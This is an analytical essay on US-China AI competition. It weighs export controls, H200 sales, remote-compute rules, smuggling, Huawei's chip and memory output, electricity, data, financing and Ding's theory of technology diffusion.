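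McGuire had calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived, because Beijing imposed its own limits. Chinese customs officials initially blocked the chips, according to reports cited by TIME. By May the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia had delivered none. One source said the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

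Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter ending October 25, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. But about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. An H200 does about as many calculations as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong represented roughly two thirds of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason.

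Beijing evidently accepted a chip shortage that it could have eased. McGuire saw its earlier refusal of H20s as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Financial Express attributes the H200 limits to a policy of encouraging companies to use Chinese processors. Both explanations are plausible, and in either case the government's strategy left Chinese labs with fewer chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

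Blocking a chip's export doesn't prevent people from using it over the internet. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the chips, but they appeared able to rent time on them in other countries.

The rule that took effect on November 19 tries to close this gap. It works as follows:

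1. Anyone exporting advanced chips must find out whether the data centre receiving them serves companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another listed country.
2. The exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give those companies more than a set amount of computing power.
3. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence too if it starts providing that much.
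4. A data centre that refuses to identify its customers is a warning sign, which the exporter must resolve before shipping.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes these provisions. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil and the four Asian countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that existing services above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the deadline as February 17, 2027 (SI, for superintelligence, is VOA's term for AI).

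*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s in one data centre or a linked group. That is very low for frontier work. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that pre-training Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. At 30% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would need about 20 months to do that. A Chinese company could still rent enough for small experiments or for serving a modest number of users.

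The rule may not survive in court. BIS now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited these services, but it used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also lobbied for a new law to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed one.

### Evidence that denial works

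Huawei's output is the best evidence for the control account. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Ascend chips are also much weaker on average, so Huawei's total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even the top of Epoch AI's range is 6%. A year earlier, McGuire forecast 4% using deliberately generous assumptions.

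Memory is the main constraint. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Half will use slower memory that suits only some tasks, and most of the rest depend on a stockpile of foreign HBM that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM, its disadvantage would look like this:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73-fold | 11-fold |
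| Compute per gigabyte of that memory | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute produced (the product of the two) | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

By 2028 China would have much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Huawei's weaker processors would have become nearly as big a problem as the memory supply. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's HBM production grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12–18% as much compute in 2030 as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

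Comparing only Huawei with Nvidia leaves out part of each country's supply. The Chinese company Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and Google and Amazon design their own chips in the United States. The gap is also smaller for running models than for training them, because running them often depends more on how fast memory can supply data. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei would still be far behind even if these estimates were considerably wrong.

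Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the shortage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other records that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. By that estimate, it has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

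The number of chips in a country may matter less than the number a single lab can assemble. CSIS argued that China could concentrate enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 processors, and might keep up for some time afterwards. It expected this strategy to fail once training a frontier model took millions of chips. Horinger's size suggests that China is already falling behind with Huawei chips alone, though Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips at home and abroad. CSIS also warned that China might hide large data centres inside industrial sites such as aluminium smelters, so satellite images could miss some.

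Chip shortages have also affected how well Chinese models run. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, users complained that it was slow, and the company publicly agreed. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that the shortage helps explain why Chinese labs give their models away. If a lab doesn't have enough chips to serve its users, foreign companies can host its model on theirs. Limits on chips may therefore have helped Chinese models spread.

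The newest evidence concerns Moonshot, which rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas suppliers. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, a person who knows the company's operations says Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute, and thinks capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. The source thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027.

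A model falls further behind until its successor arrives, so doubling the interval between releases from six months to 12 would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as competitive on release as before. But the forecast comes from an anonymous account and assumes a complete cut-off. Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The effect will also differ between labs. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, some of which train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

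Z.ai's delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, is a less certain example. Sources told Reuters that the new rule could push its release into 2027, but one of them also blamed American labs' defences against distillation. Kyle Chan told VOA that these defences are likely to affect smaller updates sooner, while limits on remote compute would greatly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in late November, a smaller model that it says matches others up to four times its size.

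### Smuggled chips

The most direct objection to the control account is that China gets banned chips anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

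Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up publicly alleged diversions, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It then made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are encouragingly close, but both methods require guesses about hidden activity. For the first estimate, Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists detect about 25% of smuggled chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

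In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Trade records also suggest large hidden flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Supporters of controls can reply that 660,000 is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, and roughly what one American lab, xAI, had at the time. Smugglers charge up to twice the normal price, and many dealers sell a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time, which makes it hard to assemble a large cluster. Smuggling memory for Huawei wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI considered an implausible case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, and found that Huawei's output would still be only about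 11% of Nvidia's.

That reply is convincing on the global balance but weaker on individual labs. A third of a country's compute could support several developers the size of Moonshot, and without the smuggled chips the American advantage would be about ten to one instead of seven to one. Smuggling shows that officials can't count chips as reliably as the control account assumes, though they can still keep most chips out.

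### Training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that the company had used them for some of the training. The model seemed to show that China could do without Nvidia. A leaked transcript of a talk with investors then quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company had about 16,000 Huawei processors, equivalent to about 4,000 recent Nvidia ones.

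Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that such a fleet could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, which mostly means running finished models many times. They find no evidence that DeepSeek did the pre-training on Huawei chips. Counting four Huawei chips as equal to one Nvidia chip is reasonable for running models, but for frontier training they estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei Ascends. In training, all the chips must constantly exchange updates, and one failure can hold up thousands of others.

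The delivery company Meituan has a stronger example. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of those parameters for each token, and it learned from 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the run took

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations.

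Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find Meituan's account feasible and consistent, and estimate that the training run took about 33 days. Meituan's model performs like the leading labs' cheaper models, well below the frontier. It was trained with about a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4.

China can train large models on its own chips, but slowly. One estimate is that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could repeat Kimi K3's pre-training in about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s would need five. A run as large as Grok 4's would take the Huawei cluster nearly three years. Chinese labs can also keep designing models that need less compute. American controls can delay Chinese models and make them more expensive, but not prevent them. This weakens any claim that controls can keep China out of frontier AI, but it is consistent with China catching up without ever taking the lead.

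### The incentive to build substitutes

In the Asia Society essay, Alvin Graylin argues that denying China chips speeds up the development of Chinese alternatives. Once China has its own chips, the United States will have less to bargain with. Huawei could also benefit from having captive customers. Much of the quality of Nvidia's CUDA software comes from years of fixing problems that demanding users found, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could help improve Huawei's CANN in the same way. Chinese labs also tend to publish their designs, which may make it easier to build chips and software around them.

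McGuire replies that the substitutes are falling further behind. Huawei's own plans in 2025 included a new chip with less processing power than the one before, and showed Nvidia's lead per chip growing from fivefold to seventeenfold by 2027. Epoch AI also expects that lead to reach about 17.5-fold next year. Huawei's best hope is to stack layers of circuits, which would fit in more transistors without finer printing. Its first AI chip with this technique is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's.

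Beijing's treatment of the H200 also bears on Graylin's argument. If denial were the main reason for China's drive for independence, an offer of better chips should have weakened that drive, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. The earlier controls may have produced this resolve, since a country that has lost its supply once has good reason not to depend on it again. Even so, selling more chips now may not reverse it.

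How much the incentive matters depends largely on the time horizon. Someone who expects AI to reach a decisive threshold before 2030 can accept everything Graylin says and still favour denial, because the substitutes would arrive too late. If decades of ordinary competition lie ahead, a few years' delay may not be worth creating a rival chip industry. CSIS adds that China might bypass the current technology, as its carmakers did when they took the lead in electric vehicles without mastering petrol engines. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical for seeing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

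### Retaliation with rare earths

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and polishing materials, including some that chipmakers need. It refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. That October it announced much wider rules covering foreign goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. The October rules resembled America's claim to authority over foreign products made with American technology.

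After Trump and Xi met at the end of October 2025, China suspended the wider rules for a year. The United States also suspended one of its controls for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). That rule had automatically extended American trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. China thus won a real concession, though the main limits on chips and equipment stayed in place. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has also promised countermeasures against the November 2026 rule, without naming them.

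Defenders of the controls reply that new refining plants can erode China's position in rare earths within years, because other countries have deposits and know how to refine them, whereas nobody has copied ASML's EUV machines. They add that China has more to lose if the chip trade breaks down, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

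Neither reply helps much in the short run. A factory that runs out of magnets may have to stop within weeks or months, while a lab that can't buy new chips keeps using its old ones for years. In a confrontation, the United States could therefore come under pressure to relax its chip controls long before they had their full effect.

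## Electricity, data and money as sources of control

Advanced chips fit well with the view that frontier AI competition is a struggle for control, because they are scarce, a few governments can keep most of them from a rival, and a shortage already limits Chinese labs. Supporters of this view often cite electricity, data and money too. The same test applies to each of these, namely whether it is scarce, whether anyone can deny it to a rival, and whether a shortage limits anyone now.

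### The argument that power will decide

Many who think electricity will decide the outcome are American. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that power is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned Washington of an "electron gap" with China. It also quotes Elon Musk's prediction that China will eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because it is adding generating capacity so quickly. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts (GW) by 2028. OpenAI, Musk and Anthropic all want faster permits and more power plants, so they have a reason to stress the shortage.

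Chinese state media make the same case with more satisfaction. In the Global Times article *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, Li (2026) compares AI to a barrel that holds only as much as its shortest stave allows, and identifies electricity as the shortest stave for the United States.

In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, the Shanghai economist Andy Xie (2026) expects AI models to become interchangeable, like steel. Companies would then have to compete on cost. Because Xie considers electricity the main cost of running a model, he concludes that the country with the cheapest power will win.

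### Power in China and the United States

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030. Data centres use a much smaller share of electricity in China than in the United States. But the United States has far more data centres.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | about 4.4 trillion kWh |
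| Share used by data centres | 1.6% (2025) | 4.7% (2024) |
| Data-centre capacity, SemiAnalysis | 24 GW | 56 GW |
| Data-centre capacity at end of 2025, IEA | 28 GW | 52 GW |
| Expected capacity in 2030, IEA | 67 GW | 100 GW |
| Usual time to build a data centre | 12–18 months | 18–24 months |

The figures of 24 and 56 GW come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* reported them in October. They aren't quite comparable because, according to World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*, China's 24 GW is capacity already delivered, while the American 56 GW is for the end of 2026. The International Energy Agency's figures, reported by Caixin Global (2026), are higher for China at an earlier date, so the agency and SemiAnalysis must define capacity differently.

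Neither count is limited to AI. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, much less than the 80 GW the IEA counts in these two countries alone. China has another 50 GW on the way, but that includes about 30 GW that companies have announced and not yet started planning or building.

China's cheap power is also concentrated in certain regions. Data centres in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with a large surplus of wind and coal power, pay about 0.358 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, while industrial users in Beijing pay around 0.80 yuan (12 cents). Xie notes that sending solar power from the western deserts to the east can easily double its cost, which is a good reason to build data centres in the west. Construction there can be very fast. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports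 that the wind-turbine maker Envision finished the first 120 megawatts of a campus in Ulanqab in under a year, at what SemiAnalysis estimates was a fifth of the American cost.

In the United States, the difficulty is getting connected to the grid. Grid operators must study how each new power plant or data centre will affect the network, and they have a long backlog. Works in Progress reports that the median wait to connect a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that transformers, which used to arrive within 24 to 30 months, now take four or five years.

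Some of the alarming numbers are less informative than they look. Li cites an estimate that American grid operators will serve only 28% of the more than 1,000 GW of connections that data centres have requested. But 28% of 1,000 GW is 280 GW, five times the country's entire data-centre capacity, so most of the requested data centres were never going to be built. NYU DRI repeats a widely quoted claim that nearly half of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace that claim to an April Bloomberg article, reject it, and recommend that analysts check the filings for each site instead.

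American companies have also found ways to get power without relying on the grid. Li mentions an Amazon campus in Texas with its own 7.65 GW gas plant. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also lists a December 2025 article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Gas turbines for on-site plants are in short supply, however, and some deliveries have been delayed to 2030. Limited power supply probably slows American companies and raises their costs, but it hasn't stopped them from building ever larger sites.

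### A year's electricity against the cost of the chips

The size of the electricity bill can be worked out for a real site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre in Ulanqab with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, which ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, may use. Its computing equipment draws an estimated 221 megawatts, and the site cost $8.4 billion. If it ran at full power all year at the local price, the bill would be

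221,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.358 yuan ≈ 693 million yuan,

or about $103 million. Allowing another 20% for cooling and losses makes it $124 million.

The chips cost far more than the electricity. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. At that price the buildings cost about $1.3 billion, leaving $7.1 billion for chips and other hardware. ChinaTalk assumes such hardware lasts three years, so it costs $2.4 billion a year, about 19 times the electricity bill. Doubling the price of power would raise the site's yearly costs by only a few per cent. ChinaTalk modelled a 400-megawatt data centre in each country and calls electricity and water "essentially rounding errors".

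Xie's argument therefore fails at current hardware prices. A glut of chips would strengthen it, because owners would rent out idle chips for little more than the cost of running them, but rents for AI chips are currently rising.

Waiting for electricity costs much more than buying it. If the Ulanqab hardware sat unused for six months awaiting a power connection, it would lose a sixth of its three-year life, worth about $1.2 billion, or more than nine years of electricity bills. An American company with chips ready to install can therefore afford to pay a great deal for gas turbines that let it start sooner, and for such a company the "electron gap" matters mainly because of the delay it causes.

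### Power without chips, chips without connections

Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured China's AI hubs and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). But Ma (2025) argues that China struggles to turn electricity into compute because its own chips are inefficient, whereas the United States is short of power. Ma cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said it had become more accurate to say "we're short on power" than short of processors.

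Goldman Sachs estimates, according to World Journal, that Chinese AI chips do only 10–30% as much computing per watt as imported ones. At 20%, a Chinese data centre needs five times the electricity for the same work. Abundant power lets China tolerate that inefficiency, and this may be the main way power contributes to Chinese AI. But it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Goldman also found that Chinese customers were moving into new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because chips were scarce.

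National totals suggest that electricity and buildings are not the main constraint on China's AI compute. By SemiAnalysis's count, China has about 43% as much data-centre capacity as the United States, but it has received only about a seventh as much AI compute since 2022. If they were the main constraint, those two ratios should be much closer.

Neither the United States nor China can cut off the other's electricity, because each generates its own. Grid equipment is the closest thing to a chokepoint. China is the world's largest producer of transformers and switchgear, and American builders import some of theirs from China, so Beijing could slow construction by withholding them. Otherwise, only Americans can deny power to an American lab. The utility AEP Ohio paused all new data-centre connections because its network couldn't take the load, and local opposition blocked or delayed projects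 worth tens of billions of dollars in 2025.

### Four kinds of data

Copying data costs almost nothing, and the owner still has it afterwards. Whether a company can keep data from its rivals depends on the kind of data.

Developers collect public text from the web for pre-training. Good writing is in limited supply, but the supply is much the same for every developer. Websites can block the programs that collect their pages, and copyright suits can make some of the text expensive, but neither gives one lab exclusive use of the text.

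Developers pay to license material such as news archives, books and forum posts. An exclusive contract could keep an archive from competitors, but publishers usually earn more by licensing it to several developers. Google and OpenAI both bought access to Reddit's posts in 2024. There is little public evidence that any single archive has changed a frontier model's rank.

User interactions are records of what people ask a model, which answers they accept and where they correct it. A company can keep these records to itself if it runs the model, but when a lab publishes a model's weights, other companies often run it instead. Zhang, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, summarises an Epoch AI study of Z.ai's release of GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies can host the same model. A day after the release, Z.ai had 12 competitors hosting the model.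 Within 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic had fallen from 88% to 22%, although total use of the model had grown by 17%. Most of the revenue, and anything that could be learned from most of the conversations, was by then going to other companies.

The number of users alone doesn't seem to be decisive. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, and DeepSeek's has about 130 million. Yet Kimi K3, which topped a coding leaderboard in July, came from Moonshot, a much smaller company than ByteDance. Casual chats may be much less useful than records of skilled people doing difficult work, such as programmers using coding agents. That would favour companies with many professional customers, but these companies don't publish comparisons that would show how much.

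The best evidence that data matters comes from the checkable tasks that developers write for reinforcement learning, since reasoning models learned largely from them. A lab can keep its tasks secret, but it can't stop a rival from writing similar ones or using distillation to copy some of what its model learned. The rival mainly needs experts, compute and money.

Factory data may be an exception. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from an American congressional commission on China, argues that using AI in manufacturing and robotics could give China specialised data that American labs can't easily reproduce. A machine's owner can keep its records private. But the commission says only that such advantages "may compound", and data about robot arms would improve robots long before it improved general-purpose models.

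### What companies spend and earn

Rhodium Group surveyed 13 listed Chinese companies for *Examining China's AI Financing* and expects their capital spending on AI infrastructure to double in 2026, to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). It puts American data-centre investment at about $800 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's similarly expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend over $785 billion and leading Chinese technology companies $140–165 billion, according to Caixin Global.

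The gap in revenue is wider. Zhang puts annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The six leading Chinese companies together make roughly a tenth of those two companies' combined total. ByteDance makes $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax about $1 billion or less each. These figures mostly leave out the money ByteDance and Alibaba make from AI indirectly, for example through advertising and cloud services.

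| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | about $800 billion | $139 billion |
| Annualised revenue of leading labs | $105 billion (two labs) | about $11 billion (six companies) |
| That revenue as a share of spending | 13% | 8% |
| Free cash flow of large cloud companies, 2025 | $191 billion | $25 billion |
| The same, first half of 2026 | $14 billion | −$2.4 billion |
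| Main outside finance | Bonds | Shares and bank loans |

Free cash flow is what a company has left after running costs and investment. The American figures are for five companies, and the Chinese figures are for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. American labs earn ten times as much as Chinese labs, but even their revenue covers only a small part of what the industry is spending. The comparison is rough because it leaves out Google's AI revenue and the cloud companies' other AI customers. Still, companies in both countries are building in expectation of future income.

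Low prices explain much of the Chinese shortfall. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of MiniMax's app users paid, close to the roughly 5% of ChatGPT users who did. But Z.ai charges about 79 yuan ($12) for a chatbot subscription, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. Open weights reduce prices further. DeepSeek's own service receives only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek models.

Even so, some Chinese labs are growing very quickly. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to Rhodium findings reported in ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

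### Whether finance is the real constraint

Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. Stan (2026) quotes this remark in *China's AI financing gap* and also quotes DeepSeek's founder, who admitted, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

The fall in AI shares has made Wright's view more plausible. The STAR 50, a Chinese index of technology companies, fell 43% between late July and late November. American shares fell too, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that the main index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. But Chinese companies depend more on the stock market for funding. The big American cloud companies raised $163 billion in net debt in the first half of 2026, and they hold hundreds of billions in cash and securities. Moody's thinks they could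 keep up their spending for 12 to 24 months without seriously damaging their credit.

Chinese labs, by contrast, had recently come to rely on eager shareholders. ifeng reports that Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. Investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. Such high valuations make it cheap to raise money, but they can fall sharply.

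The Chinese government could direct more money to frontier AI labs. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* found that state venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries, including AI, over a decade. More than 60% of the investment in Chinese chips and servers already comes from state-linked investors or from banks, most of which the state owns. Rhodium expects the government to keep favouring chips over frontier labs, but those priorities could change.

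Recent spending patterns suggest that chips have limited the largest Chinese companies more than money has. Tencent cut its capital spending in 2025 because it couldn't get enough chips, and Rhodium links this year's surge in spending partly to better supply. But DeepSeek may well be limited mainly by money, since it has no e-commerce or advertising business to fund it.

China's shortages of chips and money also make each other worse. Goldman Sachs estimates that a given amount of compute costs two to four times as much with Chinese chips as with imported ones. American companies are outspending Chinese ones nearly six to one, so if Chinese companies bought only domestic chips, American companies would add roughly 12 to 23 times as much compute. The real gap should be smaller, since Chinese companies still get some foreign chips and build more cheaply. But export controls evidently reduce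 what China's money can buy, and a lab with too few chips to serve its customers also earns less.

Governments can restrict a rival's access to chips more easily than its access to money. Since January 2025, American rules have banned some investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others, yet Chinese labs raised record sums the following year, largely at home. Washington can reduce their funding only slightly. Beijing has even less influence over American finance, where cloud companies' own lease commitments pose a greater danger. The six largest American cloud companies have about $1.2 trillion in data-centre lease commitments, according to Moody's, including over $820 billion for leases that haven't started yet. If investors lose patience before those data centres pay for themselves, American labs could lose compute without any action by a rival.

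## A third account: adoption at home and sales abroad

Chips, electricity and money help decide who can build the most capable models. Some analysts think having the best models matters less than the innovation and control accounts assume, because a country gains power by using a technology widely, whoever invented it. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that the United States won't win just because its models beat Chinese ones on tests, and that the countries that learn to turn inventions into everyday tools will benefit most. A related view is that if most of the world runs on one country's chips, cloud services and models, that country may gain influence over its customers even if its models aren't the best.

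### Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed the theory behind the first view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). It concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. Ding argues as follows:

1. A general-purpose technology raises a country's productivity only once businesses throughout the economy use it, which takes decades.
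2. Those businesses need many people with ordinary engineering skills, far more than the few who make the discoveries.
3. Some countries' schools and training systems produce these people better than others.
4. Those countries gain the most productivity and may overtake their rivals.

Many earlier theorists thought that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries, or "leading sectors". Japan's challenge to the United States is a good test because the two theories predict different results. As Drezner, Wei and colleagues explain in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Japanese companies dominated several leading sectors in the 1980s, including consumer electronics, so by the older theory Japan should have overtaken the United States. But American universities were training more people in software engineering, and computers spread faster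 and further through the American economy, while in Japan they changed services much less. The benefits were slow to appear, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity surged in the 1990s, and Japan fell back.

David Kang, one of the book's reviewers, thinks Japan had too few people to catch up with the United States. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. Those two figures can't use the same measure of output. Japan had about half as many people, so 85% of American output per person would have made its economy only about 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects a very strong yen. Ding's reply therefore doesn't answer Kang's objection. Diffusion may well explain why American productivity grew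 faster, but Japan would have needed about twice America's output per person to match the size of its economy. China, with four times America's population, would need only a quarter of America's output per person.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding points to research that estimates this early by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. Ding partly concedes this, and suggests that one reason governments neglect adoption is that its benefits are spread thinly, while subsidies for a leading sector have a few obvious winners who have a reason to lobby.

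In written testimony to the Senate intelligence committee, Ding (2023) also limited the theory's scope, saying that it concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

### Five races

*The Real AI Race*, by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre in the July 2025 Foreign Affairs, divides America's competition with China into five races. Kahl and Mitre summarise the argument in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They think the United States might narrowly lead the first race but is much weaker in the others.

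| Race | The problem for the United States | Account it fits |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate | Chinese models are only months behind | Innovation |
| To use AI in defence and intelligence | Agencies buy slowly and get new models late | Neither |
| To use AI throughout the economy | China leads in factory robots | Neither |
| To supply the world's AI stack | American companies favour rich customers | Closest to control |
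| To the bottom, by cutting corners on safety | Both countries are tempted | Neither |

The first race also draws on the control account, because Kahl and Mitre partly credit export controls for the American lead. The second and third races are about adoption. In the fourth, a government would gain influence by supplying technology instead of withholding it, and the fifth is a race that both countries would do better to avoid.

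Evidence since then suggests that the American armed forces can adopt AI quickly when they want to. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Maven system, which used Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours that February. In tests, 20 people using Maven worked as fast and efficiently as a 2,000-person targeting cell had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure output but not whether the targets were the right ones.

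### Which country is adopting faster

Chinese policy puts adoption first. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that the AI+ Initiative aims to put AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services. Robots are a particular priority. AI in physical machines is one of the main targets of a new $138 billion state venture fund, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. The manufacturer Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

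Ding nevertheless thinks the United States is better placed to adopt AI, because it has more software engineers spread across more industries. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he writes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies. He also disputes the common belief, shared by Kahl and Mitre, that China is better at turning commercial technology to military use.

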